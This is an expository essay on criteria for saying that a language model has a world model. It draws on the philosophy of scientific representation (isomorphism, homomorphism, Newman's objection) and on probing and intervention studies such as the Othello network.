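# When does a language model have a world model? Criteria from the philosophy of scientific representation

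## What it means to say that a language model has a world model

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. A world model is an internal state or structure of a network that, according to the researchers who report it, represents some part of the world. Researchers have reported several kinds in language models, including representations of board positions, maps and timelines. In one of the best-known reports, *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small network on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The network received only the names of squares in sequence, without the rules or a picture of the board. They concluded that it had nevertheless formed an internal representation of the board position.

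Legal play is not enough to make that conclusion true, since a program might produce legal moves without an internal model of the board. An internal pattern that happens to match the board may not be enough either. Philosophers of science have worked for decades on the closely related problem of what makes a map, an equation or a scale model a representation of anything. Their answers supply criteria for judging the Othello claim and others like it. Applying these criteria requires some vocabulary from both philosophy and machine learning.

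### How researchers look inside a language model

Language models do not take in words directly. Software first cuts the text into tokens, units from a fixed vocabulary that may be whole words or fragments of words. The tokenizer of GPT-4, for instance, splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics", an example from Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*. The Othello network has a vocabulary of only 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can place a disc. (The game begins with the four central squares already occupied.)

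Training consists mostly of next-token prediction. The network receives a sequence of tokens and outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. An algorithm compares these probabilities with the token that came next, then adjusts the network's weights, the numerical strengths of its internal connections, to make the correct token slightly more probable. After "To be or not to", for example, "be" should get a high probability. Developers repeat this over an enormous body of text, and they train chatbots further on example conversations and human ratings. The Othello network was trained only on next-token prediction, with moves as the tokens.

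A language model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer transforms the list, mixing in information from earlier tokens. The numbers that a layer computes for a given input are its activations. The Othello network has eight layers, each of which computes 512 numbers per move. The weights stay fixed once training ends, but the activations differ with every input, so researchers looking for something that tracks a changing board look at the activations.

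A list of 512 numbers does not look like a board, of course. To find out whether it carries information about one, researchers fit a probe, a small function that predicts a chosen property from the activations. The simplest kind is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum:

ŷ = w · x + b

Here x is the list of activations, ŷ is the prediction, and the researcher chooses the numbers w and b so that ŷ is as close as possible to the true value on a set of examples. If the property is a category, such as whether a square is empty, the probe computes one weighted sum per category and picks the category with the largest sum.

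Probes can fit accidents in the examples, so the score that counts is the one on held-out data, meaning examples that played no part in the fitting. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, kept back 1,000 games for this purpose when they probed the Othello network again. For categories the score is usually the percentage correct. For a quantity, such as the latitude of a city, it is usually R²:

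R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

The top sum adds up the probe's squared errors, and the bottom sum adds up the squared errors from ignoring the activations and guessing the average value ȳ every time. A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that only matches the constant guess scores 0. The score can fall below zero on held-out data.

A high probe score shows that a researcher can extract the information from the network's activations, but not that the network's own computation relies on it, which is why Nanda and colleagues call probing correlational rather than causal. Researchers usually test for reliance with an intervention, in which they change the activations in the middle of a run and observe the effect on the output. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, explain the procedure with grammar. A model that continues "The keys to the cabinet" should prefer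 "are" to "is". Suppose a probe can read "plural" from the activations at that point. The researcher erases the information about number and leaves the rest as intact as possible. If the model now picks the wrong verb where it used to pick the right one, it was relying on that information. Lasri and colleagues ran an experiment of this type in 2022 and found that erasure impaired agreement. In the Othello network, edits to the encoded board also shifted the predicted moves to fit the edited position.

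### What philosophers ask of a representation

Philosophers distinguish the vehicle, which does the representing, from the target, which it represents. For a street map, the vehicle is a printed sheet and the target is the layout of a city. In the Othello claim, the vehicle is a pattern of activations and the target is the position on the board.

An account of representation has to say what connects a representation to the thing it represents, and not every connection qualifies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* (2016) lists five conditions that an account should meet. One concerns models of things that do not exist, such as the ether, and another concerns the role of mathematics in science. The other three matter a great deal for neural networks.

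Representation has a direction, since a map of Lisbon represents Lisbon but Lisbon does not represent the map. Correlation is symmetric, so if the activations correlate with the board, the board also correlates with the activations. A probe score alone is therefore a problematic basis for the Othello claim.

An account of representation must also allow for misrepresentation. J. J. Thomson's early model of the atom was wrong, but it is still a model of the atom. If only accurate vehicles could represent, every error would be a case of no representation. Correlation also handles misrepresentation poorly. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) imagine a person wearing prism glasses that flip the image reaching the eyes. At first this person reaches left for an object on the right, and it is natural to say that the visual system misrepresents where things are. Yet its states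 carry exactly as much information about the scene as anyone else's, so a measure of information cannot identify the mistake.

The remaining condition is surrogative reasoning, the philosopher Chris Swoyer's term for drawing conclusions about a target by reasoning about its representation. For example, a doctor learns about a bone by studying an X-ray of it. Craig Callender and Jonathan Cohen have argued that representation itself requires only a decision, so a salt shaker can represent Madagascar if somebody stipulates that it does. Even if it can, nobody will learn about Madagascar by examining the salt shaker, and critics conclude that stipulation leaves out what makes scientific models worth having.

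Much of the debate concerns three accounts of representation. On the isomorphism account, a vehicle represents a target because a one-to-one mapping between their parts preserves the relations among those parts in both directions. On the similarity account, a vehicle represents a target because it resembles the target sufficiently in the relevant respects. On the inferentialist account, a vehicle represents a target because it is directed at the target and allows inferences about it. In their simplest forms, the isomorphism and similarity accounts cannot explain why the vehicle represents the target and not the reverse, or how a vehicle can misrepresent its target. Most of their defenders respond by adding a person who uses the vehicle to stand for the target and proposes that the two match.

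### The whole model and its internal states

This repair works well for maps. For language models, it raises the question of who is using what, and people tend to confuse two different claims. One is about what a whole language model represents for the people who use it, and the other is about what a state inside the model represents for the network.

In *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, Ruyant argues that a language model as a whole represents a class of appropriate texts, with its makers setting the standard of appropriateness, and does not represent the world directly. One of his reasons is that tokens are often fragments of words. Some models split "undesired" into "und", "es" and "ired", and a fragment can stand for part of a word but not for part of what the word is about. Another reason is that the makers trained the model on text, not on measurements of the world. Ruyant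 thinks a person who treats the model's output as a direct description of the world is misusing it, like a tourist who tries to navigate Brussels with a map of Lisbon. He extends the analysis to AlphaGo, the Go-playing system, which he regards as a model of Go games that people can use. By the same reasoning, the Othello network as a whole would be a model of Othello games.

All of that could be right and the claim made by Li, Hopkins and colleagues could still be true, because their claim is about activations. Conversely, people could learn a lot about the world from a machine even if nothing in it tracked the world from one moment to the next. The philosopher Ned Block imagined such a machine, which converses by looking up every reply in a huge table of prepared conversations. Duede (2023) argues in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* that calling these models "representations"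 mixes a functional sense of the word with a relational one. Kieval (2026) argues in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation* that the user of a network's learned representations is the network, not the human inquirer. Probes and interventions therefore explain how the network works, but they do not automatically give scientists a representation of the target that they can reason with.

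Philosophers of science designed their accounts of representation for things that people use, so applying them to activations requires an argument. Bas van Fraassen, who defends a structural account, holds that nothing represents unless someone uses it, makes it or takes it to represent. Nobody inside a network does any of these things. One response is to accept that activations represent the board only to the researchers who probe them. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) argues similarly that the significance of any world model depends entirely on human interpretation, because every model leaves something out and nothing in the system determines which omissions are correct.

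The alternative is a less demanding notion of use. Baker and colleagues describe an internal state as actually used when it has a causal effect on later processing. On this reading, the network's later layers take the place of the person reading the map. Some substitution of this kind seems unavoidable, since brains raise the same difficulty. A rat finds its way through a maze with the help of map-like patterns of neural activity, and there is no small reader in its head to consult them. Such a reader would need representations of its own. Melanie Mitchell writes in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* that what fills the role of user for models inside brains and machines is still poorly understood.

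A traveller intends a map to be a map of Lisbon, and that intention settles both that the map represents Lisbon, rather than the reverse, and what would count as an error in it. A model's later layers use its internal states without intending anything, so Millière and Buckner appeal to function instead. Their example is a frog whose neural state responds to flies and occasionally to bees. If the state represents whatever causes it, then it represents "fly or bee" and is never wrong. To say that it represents flies, and is wrong about bees, one has to say what the state is for, and theorists usually look for that in a history of selection, whether by evolution or by learning. In a network, the selection happens through training. If training has shaped a state to track whether the subject of a sentence is plural, the state misrepresents when it takes its "plural" value after a singular subject.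 This is partly testable. When the model writes a plural verb after a singular subject, a researcher can check whether the probe reads "plural", push the activations towards "singular", and see whether the model then writes a singular verb.

The case for applying the philosophers' criteria to a network's internal states thus depends on the claim that training selected the state because it tracks this target, and not merely something correlated with it. This is easy to believe for grammatical number, because agreement helps predict the next word, but much harder to believe for cities and historical dates, because next-token training scores the network only on text.

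### Several senses of "world model"

The term "world model" is older than language models and has never had one meaning. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* traces the idea to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who suggested in 1943 that an organism carries a "small-scale model" of reality in its head and tries out alternatives on it before acting. Craik's model both represents how things are and simulates what would happen next, two functions that later writers often separate.

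In the weakest current sense, a language model has a world model if a simple function can recover some aspect of the current state of the world from its activations. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) propose this definition in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, with conditions that exclude trivial cases. They deliberately do not require the model to be able to simulate the results of actions.

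In reinforcement learning, where programs learn by acting and receiving rewards, a world model takes the current state and a possible action and predicts the next state, so that a planner can compare actions before choosing one. A language model can make such predictions in words. The survey *World Models* (2026) gives the example of WebDreamer, in which a language model describes what would probably happen after each possible action in a web browser before the system chooses one. Here "world model" refers to a role that the whole language model plays, and success in that role does not establish what the model's activations represent.

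Cognitive scientists often use "world model" in a still stronger sense, to mean a theory of what causes what. Mitchell gives the example of a photograph of a street scene. People who look at the photograph can say why the pedestrians are behaving as they are and what would happen if an approaching driver sounded the horn.

Jacob Andreas, a computer scientist at MIT, has arranged possible world models on a scale, which Mitchell explains with the solar system. A look-up table answers only the questions whose answers are stored in it. A map shows which planet is closest to the Sun. Predicting the planets' relative positions tomorrow requires an orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets. Only a simulator that includes gravity can show how the Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were five per cent heavier. The scale is useful because it replaces "does it have a world model?" with the question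 of which queries the model can support and how much work is left to the user.

Researchers also disagree about the target, that is, what a world model should represent. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (2026) contrasts a realist view, on which a world model should mirror the structure the world has independently of any observer, with a pragmatist view, on which it should capture the differences that matter for the system's goals. A hunting tiger, for example, needs to know where its prey is but doesn't need to simulate particles.

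Prominent researchers disagree about whether language models have world models, partly because they dispute what goes on inside the networks and partly because they use the phrase in different senses. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, holds that a network trained to predict the next word in many different texts learns a compressed and usable representation of the world behind them. Subbarao Kambhampati, of Arizona State University, attributes the success of language models largely to approximate retrieval from memorised training data. Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning, takes a similar view and wants new architectures built around world models for planning. A probe that reads an Othello board from a network's activations is evidence for a decodable state, but it leaves open whether the network can simulate how the game would continue, so a reader could accept the Othello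 claim and still agree with LeCun.

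## Isomorphism and homomorphism as conditions on representation

An Othello board is a grid of discs and a network's activations are lists of numbers, but the two could still share a pattern of relations. The isomorphism account defines representation in terms of such shared patterns, and philosophers have spent decades attacking, weakening and repairing that definition. Their arguments depend on some simple mathematics.

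### Structures and mappings

In logic, a structure is a set of objects A together with some relations on that set:

⟨A, R₁, …, Rₘ⟩

A relation here is just a list. For a group of people, "taller than" is the list of all pairs in which the first person is taller than the second. All that matters is how many objects there are and which of them stand in which relation, not what the objects are or what the relation means.

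Now take a second structure ⟨B, S₁, …, Sₘ⟩, in which each relation Sⱼ corresponds to Rⱼ. An isomorphism is a function f that pairs the objects of A one-to-one with all the objects of B and satisfies, for every relation and all objects:

Rⱼ(a₁, …, aₙ) if and only if Sⱼ(f(a₁), …, f(aₙ))

The mathematician Max Newman gave a simple example of isomorphism in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928). If we draw a dot for each person in a group and join two dots with a line whenever those people know each other, the drawing is isomorphic to the group, although dots are nothing like people and a line is nothing like an acquaintance.

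A homomorphism needs to preserve relations in one direction only, and it may send several objects to the same place:

if Rⱼ(a₁, …, aₙ), then Sⱼ(f(a₁), …, f(aₙ))

Newman's essay also illustrates this with a map of the London Underground, which merges all the halls and passages of each station into a single dot but preserves the connections between stations.

A partial isomorphism allows for ignorance. Newton da Costa and Steven French, who developed the idea, split each relation into three lists: the cases where it holds (R⁺), the cases where it does not hold (R⁻), and the cases that are still undefined. The mapping then has to satisfy two conditions:

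R⁺(a₁, …, aₙ) if and only if S⁺(f(a₁), …, f(aₙ))
R⁻(a₁, …, aₙ) if and only if S⁻(f(a₁), …, f(aₙ))

Together these conditions send undefined cases to undefined cases, so two structures can match even when not everything about them is settled. This suits models that scientists are still developing. Mary Hesse's discussion of the billiard-ball model of a gas has a similar threefold division. Gas molecules share motion and impact with the balls but not colour, and there are other properties that nobody yet knows whether they share.

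### A walker on five positions

Imagine a walker on a row of positions numbered 1 to 5. At each step the walker moves left, moves right or stays, and never steps off the end. Three relations describe everything that can happen, with each pair giving the position before and after a step:

left = {(2,1), (3,2), (4,3), (5,4)}
right = {(1,2), (2,3), (3,4), (4,5)}
stay = {(1,1), (2,2), (3,3), (4,4), (5,5)}

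The ends of the row appear only as missing pairs, since no pair in "left" begins with 1 and no pair in "right" begins with 5. A lift that moves at most one floor at a time in a five-storey building has an isomorphic structure, with "down" for "left" and "up" for "right".

Now suppose that somebody keeps track only of whether the walker's position is odd or even. The relations become:

left = {(odd, even), (even, odd)}
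right = {(odd, even), (even, odd)}
stay = {(odd, odd), (even, even)}

Every step the walker can take between positions corresponds to a step between parities (odd or even), so the mapping from position to parity is a homomorphism. The step from 3 to 2, for example, corresponds to a step from odd to even. The mapping also preserves how moves change the state, since moving left or right always switches the parity and staying leaves it unchanged. A person who knows the starting parity and the list of moves can therefore keep track of the parity without knowing where the walker is.

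But that person cannot work out which moves are legal. The walker can move left from position 3 but not from position 1, and both positions are odd, so a rule based only on parity must give the same answer for both. The parity structure also doesn't distinguish left from right, since the two relations now contain the same pairs.

A system's internal state can track something real and update correctly after every move, yet still lack the information its task requires. A claim that a mapping "preserves structure" is therefore incomplete without a list of the relations it preserves.

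### Who holds which view

The structural approach grew out of the semantic view of theories, on which a scientific theory is a family of models. Patrick Suppes argued in 1960 that "model" means the same thing in empirical science as in mathematics, namely a structure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few philosophers have explicitly defended the simplest account of representation this suggests, that a model represents its target if and only if the two are isomorphic. Most have preferred a weaker condition.

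Van Fraassen's early work used isomorphic embedding, in which the structure of the phenomena is isomorphic to part of the model and the rest of the model need not match anything observed. Da Costa and French use partial isomorphism. Bartels (2006), in *Defending the Structural Concept of Representation*, uses homomorphism, and adds that homomorphism only makes something a potential representation. A separate mechanism, which may be causal or consist of somebody's intentions, picks the actual target.

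In *Structural representation and surrogative reasoning* (1991), Swoyer argued that many apparently different kinds of representation depend on structure that the vehicle shares with its target. He thought this shared structure matters because it makes surrogative reasoning possible, which means learning about the target by reasoning with the vehicle. For example, a person could work out where the lift ends up after "up, up, down" by pushing a counter along a row of five squares.

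Some of these philosophers make the ambitious claim that shared structure makes a vehicle represent its target, while others claim that it makes a representation accurate or useful. Ghins, in *The structural view of representation*, defends the more modest thesis that a representation cannot succeed without an isomorphism or homomorphism, and accepts that the mapping is not sufficient. Pero and Suárez (2016), in *Varieties of Misrepresentation and Homomorphism*, complain that structuralists often give evidence for the modest thesis and then assert the ambitious one. I think they are right, and that most of the objections below count much more strongly against the ambitious thesis.

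### Suárez's objections and the replies

The best-known argument against requiring isomorphism is in Suárez (2003), *Scientific Representation: Against Similarity and Isomorphism*. He distinguishes the means of representation, the relations people use to draw conclusions from a vehicle, from its constituents, the relations that make the vehicle a representation. He accepts that isomorphism is a common but not universal means, and denies that it is a constituent.

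One argument against equating representation with isomorphism is purely logical. Isomorphism is symmetric, so if a drawing of dots and lines is isomorphic to a group of people, the group is also isomorphic to the drawing. But the group does not represent the drawing. Isomorphism is also reflexive, since everything is isomorphic to itself, yet most things do not represent themselves. Finally, isomorphism is transitive, but representation need not be. Suárez, in *An Inferential Conception of Scientific Representation*, gives the example of an engineer's diagram of the Forth Rail Bridge. The diagram represents the bridge, and the bridge is an emblem of Edinburgh, but the diagram does not represent Edinburgh.

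Homomorphism, unlike isomorphism, is not symmetric. There is a homomorphism from the walker's positions to odd and even, but none in the other direction. A homomorphism back would have to send "even" to a position both one step to the left and one step to the right of the position for "odd", which is impossible on a row. Homomorphism is still reflexive, because every structure has a homomorphism to itself. Bartels answers that these logical objections apply only to a theory of actual representation, and that homomorphism was meant to explain potential representation.

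Structure alone cannot determine what an equation is about, because different things can share the same structure. A pendulum and a certain kind of electric circuit have the same mathematical structure, and so do Newton's law of gravity and Coulomb's law of electrostatic attraction. Riemann and other mathematicians also studied non-Euclidean geometries long before Einstein used them, but this work did not amount to discovering general relativity.

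Misrepresentation causes more trouble for the simple account. A map of Lisbon with one street in the wrong place is not isomorphic to Lisbon, so on this account it is not a map of Lisbon. Some philosophers accept this. Ruyant cites Anjan Chakravartty and Michael Poznic as treating "representation" as a success term, which would mean that a failed representation isn't a representation. That view is consistent, but it makes it very hard to say what is wrong with the map. Partial isomorphism helps when a map leaves a street out, provided the relations involving that street count as undefined in both structures, but it is much less clear how it helps when the map puts the street in the wrong place.

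Bartels replies by separating a vehicle's content from its target. Suppose a vehicle has the right homomorphism to structures A₁ and A₂ but not to A₃ or A₄. If the mechanism picks A₁ as the target, the vehicle represents A₁ correctly. If it picks A₃ instead, the vehicle misrepresents A₃ and neither represents nor misrepresents A₄.

Pero and Suárez point out that, on this account, the mechanism alone determines what the vehicle represents. A₃ and A₄ both lack the homomorphism, and they differ only in that the mechanism picked one of them. Structure also can't identify the error when the mechanism picks A₁ and somebody takes the vehicle to be about A₂, since both have the required homomorphism. This seems right as an objection to the ambitious thesis. But it leaves a sensible view on which something other than structure, perhaps the history of training, would settle what an activation pattern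 is about, and structure would settle whether the pattern is accurate. This view suits neural networks because Bartels allows the mechanism to be causal.

Pero and Suárez also test whether homomorphism can accommodate inaccurate models. They define two basic kinds of inaccuracy:

abstraction: Rⱼ(a) holds, but Sⱼ(f(a)) does not
pretence: Rⱼ(a) does not hold, but Sⱼ(f(a)) does

The walker example illustrates both pretence and abstraction. Suppose we add to the structure the property "can move left", which is true of positions 2, 3, 4 and 5. A model that tracks only parity must either assign this property to "odd" or not. If it does, it falsely represents the walker as able to move left from position 1, which is pretence. If it does not, it omits the fact that the walker can move left from 3 and 5, which is abstraction. A homomorphism allows the pretence but by definition rules out the abstraction,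 because it must preserve every relation that holds in the target. Pero and Suárez argue that nearly all scientific models involve abstraction. The billiard-ball model of a gas involves both errors, since it leaves out the real dependence of viscosity on density and temperature and makes viscosity depend on the size and shape of the container.

A structuralist can avoid this problem by removing viscosity from the list of relations that make up the target's structure. The model can then be homomorphic to what is left. But the same method works for nearly any model and target, so whether a model meets the condition now depends on who chose the list and why.

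### Where the target's structure comes from

Isomorphism is a relation between structures, but a gas is a collection of molecules that does not come with a list of labelled relations. Pero and Suárez concede in a footnote that a physical object has a structure only under a description, and that every real object fits many such descriptions. Van Fraassen had made a similar point in 2008. Somebody therefore has to choose which objects and relations to count before anyone can ask whether a model is isomorphic to a phenomenon.

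A person's walk along a corridor has positions 1 to 5 only because someone divided the floor into five parts and decided to ignore everything else about the walk. Another observer could record the distance to the nearest wall, or which foot is in front, and each choice would give the same walk a different structure.

Suppes proposed that the target's structure is a data model, a cleaned-up record of measurements. One objection is that scientists want to represent the phenomenon and not only their records of it. Van Fraassen replies that for the person using the model there is no practical difference between the two. Other philosophers locate the structure in the physical system itself, but they must then explain which of its many structures they mean. The physicist Max Tegmark defends the most radical option, that physical things are mathematical structures, but this is a lot to accept for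 the sake of a theory of representation.

This problem is fairly mild for a board game, because the rules already specify the squares, the discs and the legal moves, but it is much worse for a city or a period of history.

### Newman's argument

Newman wrote his paper against a claim in Bertrand Russell's *The Analysis of Matter* (1927). Russell held that people know their own perceptions directly, but that all they can infer about the world beyond them is its structure. Newman replied that such knowledge would amount to almost nothing. His argument takes only a few steps:

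1. Suppose that people know just this about the unperceived world: there is some relation R among its events, and with respect to R the events have the structure W.
2. In logic, any set of pairs counts as a relation.
3. If there are as many events as there are objects in W, some function g pairs them off one-to-one.
4. Let S be the relation in W, and define R by copying it across: R = {(g(x), g(y)) : (x, y) is in S}.
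5. R is a set of pairs, so it exists, and by construction the events have the structure W with respect to it.
6. The construction used no fact about the events except their number. The claim in step 1 is therefore true of any collection of the right size.

This structure is easy to reproduce with ordinary objects. We can pair a mug, a key, a coin, a stamp and a spoon with positions 1 to 5, then define "left" as the list (key, mug), (coin, key), (stamp, coin), (spoon, stamp), and define "right" and "stay" in the same way. The objects then have exactly the walker's structure. There are 120 possible pairings, and each gives a different relation that works equally well as "left".

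Russell conceded the point in a letter to Newman in April 1928, writing that he had read the article "with great interest and some dismay". He added that he had never really meant that only structure is known, and that he had assumed all along that certain relations of overlap in space and time hold both among perceptions and among unperceived events. Demopoulos and Friedman reprint the letter at length in *The Concept of Structure in The Analysis of Matter*.

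### Restricting the relations

The natural response to Newman is that the relation between the coin, the key and the mug is fake, because the key and the mug have nothing in common with the coin and the key except that both pairs are on the list. Newman anticipated this. He called such relations "fictitious" and argued that allowing only real ones would not help. His example has four events named a, α, β and γ. Suppose that the required structure links a to each of the others and contains no other links. The relation "has a name from a different alphabet" has this structure, and although it is silly, it is more than a list of pairs.

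So the structuralist has to exclude arbitrary relations too, and allow only important ones. Newman thought this could not work for Russell, who claimed to know nothing about the relations except which events they connect, and so could not call one more important than another. Rudolf Carnap met the same difficulty in 1928 when he tried to define all scientific concepts by their structure. He restricted the relations to "founded" ones, which correspond to something natural that people can experience, and suggested that foundedness might be a basic concept of logic. Demopoulos and Friedman find this suggestion absurd, as Newman would have. But they object to calling the concept logical, so someone willing to use non-logical facts about the world can still distinguish natural relations from arbitrary ones, given an independent account of what makes a relation natural.

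Another response, taken in *Understanding Russell's Response to Newman*, is to identify relations by their meaning rather than by the list of pairs they relate. Philosophers of mind have tended to appeal to use instead. Artiga (2026) describes structuralism about mental representation as the view that a system uses a structural correspondence to carry out a task, and *Structural representations* calls structural similarity a "fuel of success" for the system that exploits it.

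All of these replies require more than structure alone, which is a small concession outside Russell's theory of knowledge. Newman said that statements about structure become informative once they concern a definite, given relation. His drawing of acquaintances is informative because the relation is "joined by a line", and anyone can check where the lines are.

### What a network would have to show

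Suppose a researcher trains a network on lists of the walker's moves, with every walk starting at position 3, and then claims that its activations are isomorphic to the row of positions. Newman's argument applies to this claim. If the network produces different activations for different lists of moves, the researcher can sort the activations into five groups according to where the walker is, and copy the relations "left" and "right" from the positions to the groups. Even a network with random weights would usually pass this test. To make the claim informative, the researcher has to add three things.

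The researcher has to specify the target structure, preferably before looking at the activations. A match to the full row with its legal moves might explain how the network avoids predicting "left" at position 1, but even a perfect match to parity would not.

The researcher also has to specify relations among the activations without mentioning the walker. One candidate is order along a single direction. The researcher could fix a weight vector w and say that one activation pattern x is to the right of another if its weighted sum w · x is larger. The claim could then be false, because the sums might not follow the order of the positions on new walks. A list of pairs copied from the old walks would not cover new ones, so success on held-out data is evidence against this crudest kind of fictitious relation. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg similarly limit the choice by requiring the function that recovers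 the state to be simple.

An exact isomorphism between individual activation patterns and positions is too strict a requirement here. The walker is back at position 3 after both "left, right" and "stay, stay", but the network's activations will probably differ between the two cases. If so, many patterns correspond to one position, and the many-to-one mapping runs from the vehicle to the target, whereas in Bartels's account it runs from the target to the vehicle. A researcher who claims a homomorphism should therefore state its direction.

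Finally, the researcher needs a reason for choosing these relations among activations. Order along a direction is a mathematically natural relation, but a network could have activations ordered this way and compute its predictions from something else. If its later layers respond to that order when they predict the next move, the researcher has a much better reason for choosing it, which the structure alone could not provide.

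## A definition of "world model" for neural networks

In 2025, Li and colleagues proposed a definition that uses a simplified picture of the world, called M. The world maps to M, the activations also map to M, and the network contains a world model if the two mappings agree. This avoids requiring a one-to-one mapping between activations and positions of the walker, which would be too strict because many activation patterns can correspond to one position. The mappings to M can easily agree for uninteresting reasons, so most of the definition consists of conditions that exclude them.

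### The diagram, one arrow at a time

Li and colleagues illustrate the definition with a 2017 experiment. Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews and found that a single neuron, one number among the network's activations, predicted whether a review was positive or negative as well as the best systems of the time.

The diagram starts with the world W, which here includes the reviewers and their feelings. An observation function α turns the world into data. In this case α is the whole process by which people write reviews and somebody collects them, and its result is the input X, the text. The network turns X into an output Y, its prediction of the next character. To look inside, researchers cut the network at some layer. The part before the cut, f₁, computes the activations Z from the input, and the part after it, f₂, computes the output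 from the activations:

W —α→ X —f₁→ Z —f₂→ Y

Two more arrows lead to M, which here is the writer's sentiment. The modelling function φ₁ goes from the world to M, and the probe g goes from the activations to M. The network contains a world model if

φ₁ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α

where the functions on the right apply from right to left. Judging the writer's sentiment must give the same answer as collecting the review, running it through the first part of the network and reading the neuron.

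| Symbol | Sentiment neuron | Walker |
|---|---|---|
| World W | reviewers, their feelings, their purchases | the walker on the row |
| Observation α | writing and collecting reviews | writing down each move |
| Input X | text of a review | list of moves |
| Activations Z | numbers inside the network | numbers inside the network |
| Output Y | next character | next move |
| Model M | writer's sentiment | position, 1 to 5 |
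| Modelling function φ₁ | a human labeller's judgement | looking where the walker is |
| Probe g | the value of one neuron | a weighted sum of activations |

Li and colleagues describe M as a kind of homomorphic image of the process that produced the data. The comparison is loose, because a homomorphism must preserve relations and this equation includes none. If W is just a collection of situations, any function from W to M would satisfy it. The requirement that φ₁ and g be simple gives the definition its content.

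### Why both functions must be simple

Li and colleagues require φ₁ to come from a class of simple functions chosen in advance. Without this requirement, anyone could satisfy the equation by construction, much as Newman copied a structure onto arbitrary objects. They could pick any g, define φ₁ as g ∘ f₁ ∘ α, and let M be the resulting values. If g returns the seventeenth activation, then φ₁ is the value of that activation when the network processes what the reviewer wrote. This is technically a property of the reviewer, but nobody would call the neuron a model of it.

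The probe needs a limit for a different reason, because a complicated probe can compute the sentiment itself. If g were a large network, it might reconstruct the review from the activations and then classify its sentiment. Its success would show little more than that the review contained the information and that f₁ had not destroyed it. The probe g is usually a linear function, though Li and colleagues also allow a single neuron or a very small network.

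Testing a match with interventions does not remove the need to limit how complicated the mapping between activations and algorithm can be. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that without such a limit, under fairly weak assumptions, any network matches any algorithm, even when the match has to survive interventions. The researchers also tested language models with random weights, which could not work out that "Mary" should follow "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They still found mappings under which every intervention on these models had the result the algorithm predicted.

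Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, give a reason to prefer linear probes that does not depend on taste. They consider two language models that give identical output scores for every input. Under standard assumptions, the final activations of one model are an invertible linear transformation of the other's, plus a constant shift. A probe should not detect a property in one model and miss it in the other merely because the coordinates differ, so the class of allowed probes should stay the same under such transformations. Lee and Kondor prove that if the class is also finite-dimensional, it must consist of all polynomials up to some degree, with linear probes as the degree-one case. The argument covers only the final layer, and it permits quadratic probes too. It also counts against using single neurons as probes, since a change of coordinates can spread one neuron's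 value over hundreds.

There is no such argument for φ₁. The world of Amazon reviewers has no mathematical description, so Li and colleagues suggest that "simple" could mean human-interpretable, and that researchers could ask people to label examples. They admit that this class is vague. Under this criterion, whether a network has a world model also depends on human concepts. If a network tracked a real regularity that people could not yet describe, it would have no world model of that regularity until somebody found a description. The labels may also be wrong, because the diagram defines φ₁ on the world but a labeller judges sentiment from the text. A sarcastic review could mislead the labeller and the network in the same way.

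### Conditions that exclude trivial cases

Li and colleagues call a world model *learned* if no equally simple function could have read it directly from the input. Formally, there must be no simple function h from X to M such that

h = g ∘ f₁

The sentiment neuron very plausibly passes. Its probe uses a single number, so the matching test is whether sentiment can be predicted from a single character of the review, and it can't.

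The walker's position fails. Every walk starts at position 3, so let Rᵢ be 1 if move i is to the right and 0 otherwise, and let Lᵢ do the same for moves to the left. After n moves,

position = 3 + (R₁ + … + Rₙ) − (L₁ + … + Lₙ)

This is already a weighted sum of the input, so a linear probe on the bare list of moves would be right every time. A perfect score on the activations is therefore little evidence about the network. The word "learned" is slightly misleading here, because a network with random weights doesn't count moves in any useful way, and this one may well have learned to do so in training, but a successful probe would not show that.

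Parity, by contrast, cannot be read from the input moves with a linear probe. Among walks of two moves, "stay, stay" and "left, left" end on odd positions, while "stay, left" and "left, stay" end on even ones. A weighted sum adds one contribution for each move, so the scores of the two odd walks have the same total as the scores of the two even walks. The totals could not be equal if both odd scores were on one side of a threshold and both even scores on the other, as a linear probe would require. So if researchers could read parity from the activations with a linear probe, it would count as learned.

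The input can contain a model of the world in less obvious ways. Suppose a network receives only the angle of a swinging pendulum at successive moments, and its activations encode both angle and speed. The speed can already be implicit in the input, because a theorem that Floris Takens published in 1981 implies that, under mild conditions, a window of 2n + 1 successive readings contains a smooth copy of a system with n dimensions. For the pendulum, n is 2, so five readings are enough. Li and colleagues make the same point about word statistics, which already contain a rough linear model of some facts about the world.

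An *emergent* world model is one that no simple function can read from the output. There must be no simple k from Y to M such that

k ∘ f₂ = g

This excludes networks whose task forces the model on them. If researchers train a network to report sentiment, it is no surprise to find sentiment in its last few layers. (Li and colleagues do not mean that the model appears suddenly during training, which is another common use of "emergent".)

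Suppose the walker chooses among the legal moves with equal probability. A network that predicts perfectly then gives the same output at positions 2, 3 and 4, where all three moves are legal, so nobody can recover the position or its parity from that output. Parity is thus both learned and emergent, although it is useless for predicting legal moves.

The *causal* condition deals with this case. A model is causally complete if it settles the whole output, meaning that some function φ₂ from M to Y satisfies

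φ₂ ∘ g = f₂

This is rarely realistic outside small artificial tasks. The weaker condition is that M settles some aspect of the output. If q extracts that aspect, then

φ₂ ∘ g = q ∘ f₂

and the aspect must vary from one input to another. Parity fails even this. An aspect that depended only on parity would be the same at positions 1, 3 and 5, and it would also be the same at 2, 3 and 4, where the outputs are identical. It would then be the same everywhere.

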